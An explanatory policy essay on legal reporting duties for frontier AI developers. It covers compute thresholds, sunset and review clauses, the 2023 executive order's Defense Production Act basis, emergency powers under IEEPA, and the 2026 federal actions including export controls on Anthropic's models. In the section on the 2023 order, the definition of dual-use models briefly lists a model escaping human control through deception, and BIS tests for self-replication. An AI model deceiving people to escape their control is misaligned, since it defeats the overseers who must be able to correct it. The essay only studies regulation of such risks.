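# Making Frontier AI Reporting Requirements Permanent: Emergency Powers, Sunset and Review Clauses, and Changing Compute Thresholds

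## What are reporting duties for frontier models, and what do sunset and review clauses do?

A reporting duty for frontier AI legally requires a company to give a government or the public information about the most capable AI models it builds. This information may be about a model still in training, the company's tests for dangerous abilities, or an accident. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR, describes duties already in force in California and the European Union. It also covers New York's duties, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Before any of these, the United States had a federal duty based on an executive order of October 2023. That duty ended in January 2025, when a new president revoked the order.

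Whoever drafts such a duty also has to decide how long it should last. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a scheduled evaluation, but the law stays in force whatever the evaluation finds.

The case for compulsory reports starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous abilities include letting a non-expert design a new biological weapon. Such abilities can appear without warning during training, and once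 a model is public, copies and imitations spread quickly. They argued that regulators who lack information about these developments may aim at the wrong targets or choose remedies that do not work. The California Legislature later gave a more practical reason. Its findings in *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) note that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

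### Training compute

Most of these laws identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total equals the number of operations each chip performs per second, times the number of chips, times the number of seconds they run.

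Suppose one chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a round figure assumed here for the arithmetic. A developer links 100,000 of them, which gives 10^20 operations per second, and runs them for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days:

10^15 × 10^5 × 10^6 = 10^26 operations.

Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, the same cluster would need about 29 days. The total of 10^26 operations is the threshold in SB 53 and was also the threshold in the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023). That order also required reports on any computing cluster able to reach 10^20 operations per second, the size of the cluster in the example. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, which this cluster would pass in a little over a day at full speed.

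The laws count total operations, but the abbreviation "FLOPS" causes confusion because it often means operations per second, which is a speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines the unit as a speed. To reach 10^26 operations per second, a developer would need a million clusters like the one above.

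Thresholds count the arithmetic used in training, even though the worry is about dangerous abilities, mainly because a developer cannot measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. It can estimate the arithmetic in advance because it sets the number of chips and the length of the run when it draws up the budget. SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology to look for three things when it considers new definitions: a company should be able to work out before training whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first and fairly well on the second. The third is harder because an outsider needs to know the size of the cluster and the length of the run, and companies need not publish either.

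Under SB 53, the count of training operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model). A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold, though neither stage would have crossed it alone.

Compute remains a proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify frontier models, but warned that better data and algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. Some laws add a financial threshold to spare small firms. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

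### What companies have to report

The earliest report in a model's life is advance notice of its training run. The 2023 order required companies to tell the federal government about "ongoing or planned" training of powerful models, and about the physical and digital security around it. Such notice gives the government time to prepare tests and lets it ask how the company protects the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, from theft. SB 53 has no equivalent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill still before Congress, comes closer. It would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Department of Commerce. The statement would name the company, its owners and its contact people, but would not describe any particular training run.

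A published safety framework is a standing document about the company more than about any one model. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain on its website how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased weights. The company must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A government can learn from the framework what limits the company has set for itself, and can enforce them because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with what it has written. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry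 frameworks and found this obligation in all of them.

When a developer in California releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a report on that model giving the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a few other basics. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Officials can then compare the company's framework with what the company did for that model. Many developers already publish a "system card" or "model card" at launch, and SB 53 accepts that document if it contains the required items.

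Companies also use models that they have not released, for instance to write their own software, and a report at release would not cover them. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so its reach depends largely on what the company's framework commits it to assess.

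The last kind of report is the incident report, which a developer files after something has gone wrong, ideally while officials can still warn others or respond. A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice is a guide that companies may sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, it allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

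A short deadline does not help much if the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft alone would count, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had happened.

One weakness of all five kinds of report is that the developer writes them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and it caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation and would add a yearly independent audit. Governments can use reports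 to decide what to ask developers, but they need audits, inspections or whistleblowers to check the answers.

### An imaginary duty on its third anniversary

Suppose that from 1 March 2027, a law requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to send a safety summary to an agency each quarter. Three companies meet the definition, and the smallest has trained no model with more than 2 × 10^26 operations. What happens to the requirement on 1 March 2030 depends on the law's sunset or review clause, a sentence or two near the end of the act.

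With a **sunset clause**, the duty ends on a set date unless the legislature has voted to renew it, and companies then no longer owe the next summary. The duty can lapse because the legislature ran out of time or disagreed over another part of the renewal bill, even if nobody decided that the reports were useless. Supporters must assemble a majority to keep it. Sunsets can also apply to individual orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order restricting a dangerous model would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the government could renew a final order only on a new finding of risk.

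Under a **review clause**, the agency sends the legislature an evaluation on the anniversary. Even if the evaluation concludes that the summaries run to two pages and nobody reads them, all three companies must still submit the next summary, because the law stays as it is until the legislature amends or repeals it. This means that opponents of the duty, rather than its supporters, need the majority. The duty also continues if the agency misses its deadline. A sunset clause can require an identical study in the same month, but the duty ends if the legislature then does nothing.

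**Delegated power** is authority that a legislature gives an agency to fill in or change parts of a law. Suppose the act lets the agency reset the compute threshold by regulation after three years. The reporting duties then continue past that date, and the threshold stays the same unless the agency decides to change it based on its own findings. If the agency raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26, the smallest company stops reporting without any vote in the legislature. If it lowers the threshold, new companies have to report. The legislature controls this power by specifying which numbers the agency may change, in which direction, by what criteria and with how much notice. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow only increases.

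Delegation is contentious because it moves the decision about who must report from elected members to officials, though it may look like the technical option of the three. An early version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's drafters addressed opponents' concerns by replacing that power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, a change from delegation to review.

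A single law can combine these devices. It might require an evaluation in the second year, end the whole reporting duty in the fifth, and let an agency adjust the threshold.

### What "permanent" can mean

A permanent reporting duty is one with no expiry date. A later legislature can still repeal it, as it can any ordinary statute, but opponents would have to win a vote to do so. Under a sunset clause, the duty lapses unless the legislature renews it, so opponents only need to block the renewal.

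A new president can rescind an executive order by issuing another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one president signed the 2023 order on 30 October 2023, and the next rescinded it this way on 20 January 2025. The order's reporting duty had no sunset clause, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

Federal law can still displace, or preempt, a state law on the same subject that has no expiry date. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The House referred that bill to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so for now this is only a possibility. Preemption can also have a time limit. The draft Great American AI Act, which the Future of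 Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws, would displace state rules on model development for three years.

A reporting duty can also fail without being repealed or preempted. The models that worry people may come to need less compute than the threshold, or so many ordinary models may pass it that the reports go unread. A legislature that wants lasting information about frontier AI therefore has to ask which legal basis will survive a change of government, whether a time limit would improve the duty or merely end it, and how the threshold should change with the technology.

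## What happened to the first US federal reporting duty?

The 2023 order was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop very powerful models, and from anyone with a large computing cluster. Congress had not voted on such a duty. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president steer American industry toward defence needs.

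### What companies had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Commerce Department repeated the order's definition in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are useful in many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards to the version it sold.

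The order also set numerical thresholds for Commerce to update as the technology changed. The general threshold was 10^26 training operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

Besides their training plans and security measures, developers had to report who owned and held the model weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws. They also had to describe what they had done about the results. Owners of clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each contained. (The order's duties concerning foreign customers of American cloud companies rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.)

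### The power to survey industry

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to the extent he considers it "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. He may require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The power explicitly includes industry studies of whether the American industrial base can support the national defence. Presidents had long since delegated it to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industry sectors about their employment, finances and supply chains.

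Much therefore depends on how the statute defines "national defense". The definition's first sentence covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Its second sentence, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), adds certain emergency preparedness activities and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

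Section 717, the Act's sunset clause, applies to most of these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four exempt provisions, and the survey power is not among them. When Biden signed the order, the powers covered by section 717 were due to expire on 30 September 2025, so his reporting duty could have lasted only 23 months without a vote in Congress to extend it.

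### From a questionnaire to a quarterly duty

BIS first used the power on 26 January 2024, when it sent a conventional mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Such surveys are less useful when the industry changes every few months, because the agency has to work out which companies to ask, and their answers describe the industry only as it was on the day they filled in the form.

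The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have required companies to determine for themselves whether they met the thresholds and, if so, to notify BIS instead of waiting for a questionnaire. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would have covered everything the company planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification.

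A company that had already planned a training run for 1 September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS had sent questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by the end of that month, three months before training began. But a company that decided on 20 July to start a two-week run in August would not have had to notify BIS until 15 October, after the run had ended. The six-month look-ahead works well for projects planned long in advance. This probably includes most frontier projects, because developers have to secure chips and electricity early, but a company with a large cluster already running can change its plans quickly.

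After reporting once, a company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, and could stop only after seven such confirmations in a row. A developer would therefore have stayed in contact with BIS for nearly two years after its last large run.

The proposed text used a simpler trigger than the order's definition. It covered "any AI model training run using more than" 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model could do. BIS would have asked about dangerous abilities only after receiving the notice. The proposal left out models trained on biological data at the lower threshold, which BIS planned to survey separately.

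The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, even though chips perform them as a single step. Otherwise, a developer could have counted each pair as one operation and reported a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations as 0.95 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. The proposal defined training to include initial training and later fine-tuning, but it did not make clear whether a company had to add the stages together. California's later law, SB 53, is explicit on this point.

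The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C. BIS also excluded "sparsity", a technique in which chips skip multiplications by zero, from the speed calculation. Manufacturers can advertise higher speeds with sparsity, so two companies with identical hardware could otherwise have given different figures.

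BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That averages at least 333 hours per company, or roughly two working weeks per quarter for one employee, though BIS did not publish how it calculated the total. The burden looks small beside the cost of a training run at this scale. BIS also noted that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so in 2024 the rule would mostly have given the government notice of future models.

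### What the government had when the order ended

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No final rule seems to have followed, and a proposed rule is not legally binding, so the quarterly reporting system never operated.

The government did collect answers to the January 2024 survey. BIS described them as responsive to the order's requirements, and in the proposal it mentioned companies that had completed the survey, but it did not name them or say how many there were. Section 705 also prohibits publishing confidential business information from such surveys unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the answers were candid, or whether officials learned anything from them that companies had not already published. The survey does show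 that the government could make at least some developers answer questions.

The reporting duty was lost in large part because BIS proposed the rule late, more than ten months after the order and less than two months before a presidential election. If BIS had finished the rule, the new administration would at least have needed a formal procedure to withdraw it, but without a final rule, a signature was enough to end the duty.

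The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI but not BIS's power to conduct surveys. BIS held that power under the older Executive Order 13603, which delegates DPA authorities to several departments. While the DPA is in force, Commerce could in principle send AI developers another survey without a new executive order.

### Was the duty lawful?

Authors at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, objected that the administration was using a production statute to regulate AI generally. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, found the authority promising but narrow. No court appears to have settled the matter before the order ended, so the best available test is the Act's wording.

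Much of that wording favours the government. Section 705 covers "any person", which includes a software company that has never sold anything to the Pentagon. It does not require a declared emergency, and it allows the president to demand reports by regulation, with no limit on how many. The sentence on industry studies uses the word "includes", so a demand for information can be valid without being part of a study. This helps the government because BIS wanted quarterly reports with no end date, which stretches the ordinary meaning of a study.

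Under the Act, the government can collect information only to enforce or administer the Act itself. Its main tools are priority for government contracts and financial support for production, and it also allows voluntary agreements with industry. None of these lets the government set safety standards for commercial products. To ask a developer about its model, the government needs to show how the answer would help it use one of these tools or judge what industry can supply for defence.

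Commerce gave four reasons for its questions, and some meet this test better than others. It wanted to know how many companies were building such models to decide whether to stimulate development for defence use, which is close to what BIS surveys have always done. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and whether they were secure against attack, because the armed forces and their suppliers would be building them into equipment. These purposes fit the Act well enough, at least for models that defence suppliers might use.

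The fourth reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons. BIS therefore wanted the results of tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or replicate itself. Commerce argued that the results would show whether the defence industrial base needed investment to counter these dangers. The critics have the stronger argument here. A finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen might inform a decision about stockpiling vaccines, but the obvious reason to ask for it is to find out whether the model is dangerous to the public.

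The definition's second sentence, which covers critical infrastructure, offered a better justification. Software that attacks a power grid threatens such infrastructure, whether or not the defence industry ever buys it. But Commerce quoted only the first sentence in its proposal and built its case almost entirely on defence suppliers. Citing the second sentence would have given the questions about cyberattacks a much clearer basis in the definition, though it would not have removed every doubt, because protecting infrastructure still has to connect to something the Act allows the government to do.

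Critics also complain more broadly that presidents of both parties have stretched the DPA. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as having become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy, with an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He mainly criticises subsidies to favoured industries, but the same breadth made an AI survey possible. However, Congress did some of this stretching itself by adding emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure to the definition in separate laws, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

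Section 4.2 only required companies to report information to the government, so "general AI regulation" also overstates what it did. The proposed rule did not let BIS forbid or delay a training run. It also did not require companies to carry out red-team tests, only to report the results of any they ran. An administration that wanted to impose safety requirements based on the reports would have needed some other legal authority.

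So "promising but narrow" seems the fairer description, although the power is surprisingly strong in some respects. It includes inspections and sworn testimony, which would let officials check what a developer had written. But the maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, and the confidentiality rule makes the power a poor basis for public transparency. The questions about planned runs, clusters and security would probably have survived a legal challenge, but the tests for dangerous abilities and the proposal's catch-all demand for "other information" on safety and national security risks were more vulnerable.

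The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), a bill to rewrite the DPA, would ease some of these problems. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also extend the definition of national defence to public health emergency preparedness, which would give officials a firmer legal basis for asking about biological risk. A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, potentially including AI, affect activities essential to national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill's only new limit on what officials may collect with the survey power concerns sensitive personal data. The bill would not create a reporting duty for AI developers, and in August it still had no companion bill in the Senate.

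### The statute's own expiry date

Even if Trump had left the order alone, its legal basis would have lapsed within the year. Congress let the DPA expire at the end of September 2025 and did not revive it until November. Under the proposed calendar, companies would have had to submit their third-quarter notices on 15 October, during the lapse, when BIS would have had no survey power to demand them.

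The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies could not award new contracts with priority ratings, which oblige a supplier to serve the government first. Work under existing contracts could continue because section 717 of the Act protects it. A duty to file future reports is not a contract, so a company could reasonably have argued that section 717 did not cover it.

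Since the lapse, Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions. The earlier dates below come from the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the December 2025 extension.

| Extension enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 30 September 2019 |
| 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
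| November 2025, after the lapse | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act added 72 days. It is one sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between provisions on a food aid programme and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The bill that carried it, H.R. 6500, began as a bill on duty-free imports from Africa, according to its title in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended. The administration kept using the Act that autumn, and CBS News'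 *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan to spend $150 million under it to raise gasoline and diesel output.

By the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress has reauthorized provisions of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, and the earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991. This record gives some reason to expect another renewal. H.R. 7688 would move the expiry date to 30 September 2031. The yearly defence authorization bill, which carried the December 2025 extension, is another possible vehicle, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future in mid-November as uncertain and politically complicated. The main disputes were over defence spending levels and possible military action against Iran, not over whether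 the government should be able to survey AI companies.

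## How do emergency powers differ from standing regulation?

Most emergency powers in American law come from statutes that let the president use extra authority only after declaring an emergency, and only until the emergency ends. Standing regulation, meaning statutes and the rules agencies write under them, applies all the time. The Defense Production Act is a hybrid because it expires periodically, but its survey power doesn't require a declared emergency.

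| | Emergency power | Standing regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The president declares an emergency | The legislature passes a law, and an agency may then write rules |
| How long it lasts | A limited term, which the president can often renew | Until the legislature repeals the law or the agency withdraws the rule |
| What procedure comes first | A signed declaration and a notice to Congress | A vote, and for most federal rules a published draft and public comment |
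| How courts review it | They mainly ask whether the statute allows the measure | They also examine the agency's procedure and reasons |
| What it may demand | Measures on the statute's list of powers that deal with the emergency | Whatever the law specifies |
| What remains when it ends | Penalties and cases from before the end date, but no continuing duties | Penalties already incurred, plus anything the repealing law preserves |

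The most frequently used American emergency statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president control many transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. California's legislature did not have to declare an emergency before requiring reports from AI developers, or show that any particular model was dangerous that year.

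Declaring an emergency can take a day, but an agency writing an ordinary federal rule usually has to publish a draft, read the comments and explain its final choice. This is slow, as Commerce's unfinished rule on quarterly AI reports showed, but the same steps usually make a finished rule hard to withdraw quickly.

Courts rarely question a president's judgment that an emergency exists. They are more willing to ask whether the statute allows his response, but IEEPA allows a lot, including investigating, regulating and prohibiting transactions. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, from which IEEPA descends, already let the president demand "complete information" under oath about certain foreign transactions, including account books and letters. A reporting duty therefore fits within emergency law, as long as the subject has a foreign connection.

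### How a one-year emergency lasts for decades

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after its committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). The Act now governs more than a hundred emergency statutes, including IEEPA. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice continuing it in the Federal Register and sends the notice to Congress. One such message, from March 2026, continued an emergency over malicious cyber activities that President Obama had declared in April 2015 (congress.wiki, *Senate Floor*, 2026).

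The sunset clause on emergency powers is unusual because the president, who holds the powers, also decides whether to renew them. Congress has to vote to extend the Defense Production Act, whereas a president can extend an emergency by issuing a notice that it continues. Casey and colleagues report that some experts regard this renewal process as a formality.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court later held such resolutions unconstitutional, so Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents of an emergency therefore usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* argues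 that the House has used its own rules to get around this requirement.

According to Casey and colleagues, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, and 39 were still in effect. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and until 2023 Congress had never tried to end one. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and Trump renewed it in November 2025.

Procedure only partly explains why presidents keep renewing emergencies. Sanctions and asset freezes depend on the emergency behind them, so a president who lets it lapse loses bargaining power, while renewing it has almost no downside. Presidents have also used emergencies to cover gaps in ordinary law. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six emergencies that presidents declared between 1983 and 2001 to continue the export control regulations,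 whose underlying statute kept expiring. Congress passed a new export control law in 2018, yet Trump renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025.

Emergencies do sometimes lapse. According to the Brennan Center, one concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. Another emergency, protecting Russian property linked to a uranium agreement, expired in 2013, but the president had already declared a new one that protected the same property.

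Reformers want to make emergencies harder to renew. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the government watchdog group POGO, proposes requiring the president to report to Congress at each renewal on what he had done in the past year. Casey and colleagues discuss a stronger option, which would end emergencies unless Congress voted to approve them, so that an emergency's supporters would have to win a vote.

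### The duties on cloud providers

The executive order of October 2023 used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as the legal basis for its requirements on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In a message to Congress, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden said these requirements concerned foreign customers and foreign resellers of American cloud services. He relied on the national emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 and did not declare a new one.

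The order directed Commerce to propose rules under which a cloud company would report any foreign customer that used its computers to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have had to verify their customers' identities. Obama had declared the emergency to freeze hackers' property, and eight years later it served as the legal basis for reports on AI training. Presidents have one more reason to renew an old emergency if it can be useful in ways nobody expected when it began.

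IEEPA deals with foreign threats and foreign interests, so it cannot easily support a general duty on American developers. Suppose a company in Singapore and a company in California each rent the same American cluster for a month to train similar models. The cloud provider would have had to report the Singaporean company but not the Californian one, even if the Californian model turned out to be more dangerous.

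AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the 2023 order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump revoked the order, then renewed the underlying cyber emergency fourteen months later. The reporting duty therefore ended even though the emergency it rested on continued. A later president could use the same emergency to order a new reporting duty.

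### What the tariff ruling means for broad readings

Trump also used IEEPA to impose tariffs in 2025, declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people do not usually understand regulating to include taxing, and that the government could not name any statute in which it did. The eight other verbs in the provision did not authorise the president to raise revenue either.

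The majority based its decision on the wording of the Act, not on whether the emergencies were real. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided. An emergency measure can therefore have much of its effect before the courts finish reviewing it.

A duty to report is fairly easy to reconcile with the majority's reasoning, because it raises no money and "investigate" is one of the verbs in the list. The Court also described the neighbouring verbs as covering sanctions on foreign actors and control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A cloud company with foreign customers fits that last phrase well, but a California developer that trains a model on its own chips and sells it to Americans fits it much less well.

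It is unclear how courts would treat a new and ambitious use of the Act. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it takes action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Roberts relied on this doctrine too, and found it "telling" that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025. But only two justices joined that part of his opinion. Three others in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case, and the three dissenters thought IEEPA did authorise tariffs.

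Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, reads Roberts's opinion as limiting the doctrine to powers that are both unheralded and transformative. Requiring cloud companies to submit a form about foreign customers is new, but it hardly transforms the economy. A president who used IEEPA to license frontier models would be claiming a power much closer to the one the Court had just denied him. He might still win, since the case was about taxation, but he would have to explain why Congress would have authorized a software licensing system in a 1977 sanctions law without saying so explicitly.

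### The June 2026 order and the letter to Anthropic

Trump's order on frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, invokes neither an emergency nor a specific statute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

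The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. A developer can let officials use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. Those partners may receive it well before the public does. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had pushed for 14.

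Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to encourage innovation and strengthen cyber defence. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* says that developers still decide when to release their models, though the law firm expects some voluntary terms to end up in government contracts.

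Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

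*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this letter turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system in all but name. It also cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, a limit that OpenAI said the government had requested. OpenAI launched the model broadly after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given "the green light". The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it.

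The Commerce letter did not rely on the June order or on IEEPA. Just Security noted that Commerce did not publish its legal basis at the time, but a letter from members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), identified it as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists two provisions, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and the other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerning foreign military intelligence.

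The most forceful federal action against a frontier model that summer therefore came from a standing statute. Under the export regulations, Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment and without the president first declaring an emergency. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A standing law can grant a power that works as fast as an emergency power and has fewer formal limits.

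It is doubtful that the 2018 law reaches this far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Model weights are the easiest case for applying the law, because they are a technology that someone could send abroad. But Anthropic's customers use the models over the internet, and the weights never leave its servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been less necessary if the law already covered it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of the law unprecedented.

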